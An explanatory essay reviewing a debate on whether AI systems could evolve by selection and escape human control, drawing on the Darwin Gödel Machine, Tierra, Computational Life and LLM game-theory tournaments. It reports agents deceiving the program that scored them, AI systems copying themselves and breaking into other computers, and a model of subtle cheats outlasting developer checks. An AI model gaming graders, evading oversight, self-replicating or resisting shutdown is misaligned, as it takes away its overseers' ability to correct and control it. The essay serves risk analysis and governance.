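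Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which of the machine's agents become parents. None of those agents reproduces by itself outside the experiment. Boudry is right, because the machine's rules for choosing parents are fixed.

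### Can breeders lose control?

According to the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper's main objection to the comparison with farm animals is that developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system evade control. The traits farmers selected for, such as milk yield, don't help a cow escape.

Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs are now far better than any human but no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs are a weak comparison because they only output moves, whereas skills like writing code and persuading people can also help a system escape control. Boudry is right that having these skills doesn't give a system a motive to escape. But he leaves out reinforcement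 learning, which can strengthen unintended motives within a single training run, so a scheming system might emerge without any blind selection.

Another dispute concerns imperfect control, which Müller and colleagues compare to antibiotics that kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose an honest AI system leaves one copy per generation, and a cheating one leaves 1.2 copies unless its developer catches and deletes it. The developer catches crude cheats 90% of the time and subtle ones 10% of the time. On average, a crude cheat leaves 0.12 copies and a subtle one leaves 1.08. The crude cheats die out, but subtle cheats that start at 1% of the population outnumber the honest systems after about 60 generations.

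This model supports the warning but shows that control need not be perfect. If the developer caught more than one in six of the subtle cheats, these cheats would leave fewer copies than the honest systems and die out as well. The danger is that a new variant may appear that the developer catches less often.

Boudry points out that laboratories retrain models that seem deceptive, and he cites evidence that newer models score better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in the example, scores on the developer's tests would also improve greatly as the crude cheats disappeared. Better scores are good evidence of honesty only if the tests can also detect subtle deception.

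Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, but ten million uses would produce about ten failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders also selected on outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a badly behaved dog can do far less damage than an AI system that fails catastrophically.

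### Does deception need a stake in survival?

Boudry also disputes whether current language models deceive anyone. In biology, he says, deception serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth doesn't know that its wing markings mislead birds, but its genes become more common if they do. Once a language model is in use, Boudry argues, its spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. It can produce deceptive text because it learned from human writing, which is also why it can write a love letter without being in love.

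This is a good reason not to infer a survival instinct from a false statement. But training can reward a false answer that fools the grader, which makes such answers more likely even though nothing copies the network. Whether these answers work matters more to the people they affect than whether they count as "deception". The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways to deceive the program they thought would score them, though nobody had bred them through generations of blind selection.

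Müller and colleagues argue that deception could also lead to evolution. A system that can manipulate people could gain the access it needs to copy itself, and the copies could then evolve without human control. Because deception precedes blind selection in this account, evidence that today's deception did not evolve doesn't rule the account out.

### Where the two sides agree

All parties agree that blind evolution of AI systems in the wild would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion, that if AI systems competed for survival and reproduction over many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry thinks someone will probably release self-replicating AI at some point, by accident or on purpose, and he supports a ban on releasing it. Müller and colleagues want controls on replication and propose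 treating versions of a model as genetic material.

They disagree about how close this danger is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects something like the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side wins permanently. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He admits that humans are an exception, since our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction, but he argues that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated AIs that people use to hunt them. That defence works only if the domesticated AIs are reliable and at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

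Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that banning a technology also does harm, and cites deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. This objection is weak against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both sides support and which would still allow most uses of AI.

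### Parasites and replicators without a score

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, is a well-known example of selection in a digital ecosystem. Ray placed a short self-copying program in a computer's memory and let its copies mutate. He did not score the programs. They competed for memory and processing time, and the system removed old and faulty ones to make room.

The original program had 80 instructions. Parasites with only 45 soon evolved. That was too few to include the code for copying, so they ran the copying code of nearby programs. A shorter program is quicker to copy, but a parasite can't reproduce without hosts, so its fitness depends on how common hosts are. Some hosts evolved resistance, and others began to exploit the parasites.

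No program in Tierra had a goal of cheating. Parasitism spread because Ray's design let programs run each other's code. If each program could have run only its own code, a 45-instruction parasite would have left no copies.

In Tierra, Ray wrote the first replicator himself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random programs, none of which copied itself. They repeatedly joined two programs, ran the combined program, and split it again. The combined program could rewrite itself as it ran. Self-replicating programs tended to appear and spread, although the researchers had set no fitness function. This happened even without random mutation, because the programs created enough variation by rewriting one another. No replicator appeared in one very simple programming language, although one was possible.

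Both experiments show that selection can begin without anyone intending it. They provide little evidence about how likely this is with current AI, because a large language model needs a lot of memory and specialised hardware to run, so it cannot simply overwrite a neighbouring program as a program of a few dozen instructions can in these experiments.

### Language-model agents under selection

Researchers have also put language models into social dilemmas and selected among them. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes used a game in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Agents could see how their partners had recently treated others. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

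Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative than those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. The selection rule was the same for all three, so the difference came from the models, which generated the initial strategies and later variations. Cooperation also varied between runs of the same model. As in the prisoner's dilemma, selection for individual success did not always produce selfishness. In this experiment, agents could avoid helping those with a bad record.

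Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma for *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). Language models competed with classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, and the more successful players became more common. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which made them do very badly in hostile populations. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after a defection.

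The tournaments also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat can resist defectors only if another round is more likely than not. The same agent can therefore do well or badly depending on how long its matches last.

Both studies used models that are now old. Selection acted on written strategies or on the numbers of each type of player, while the models' parameters stayed fixed. The results therefore show how existing behaviours fare under a given rule, but not whether many generations of selection on the parameters would produce a new selfish motive.

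### Who decides which AI systems to copy?

bturtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, argues that language models already evolve by natural selection. They vary, modified versions keep most of their parents' traits, and developers choose which ones to copy. The most popular models on Hugging Face have millions of downloads and the least popular have none.

This is selection, but people do the copying. A chatbot would stop spreading if people stopped choosing it, while a program in Tierra would continue to copy itself.

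| System | What decides how many copies there are |
|---|---|
| A company's chatbot | The company's decisions and its customers' demand |
| A model that anyone can download | The choices of many users and developers |
| Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine | A fixed program that uses benchmark scores chosen by people |
| Programs in Tierra | Their own success at getting copied in a limited memory |

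Selection is hardest to control in models that anyone can download. Müller and colleagues argue that when many people can copy and modify a model cheaply, the result looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Some of those people may select for holding users' attention or getting past filters. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred animals without central planning, and that many breeders with different tastes produce many different breeds. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but it is still harder to control, because no single breeder can withdraw a model that others have already copied. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want central control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", but that is hardly possible for models that people have already downloaded.

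Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and another in which AI systems broke into other computers and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues agree that this ability did not evolve. For selection to act on the copies, they would have to keep running, differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and spread at different rates because of those differences.

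Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking deployed systems for five properties:

- whether they can create new instances of themselves
- whether changes to their prompts, memories or code persist in later versions
- whether something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification
- whether rewards, market success or evading controls favour some variants
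- whether they have access to outside resources, such as cloud computers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents cannot decide to reproduce. A chatbot that companies keep updating has the same three properties, but people do the copying. The self-copying systems in the tests could create new instances, but copying once doesn't start a lineage.

Rana and Singh also want developers to record which prompts, memories and modified models descend from which others. With these records, researchers could check whether variants that evade oversight leave more descendants than others. To test whether evasion caused the difference, they would then have to remove that ability from some variants and see whether those still spread as fast.
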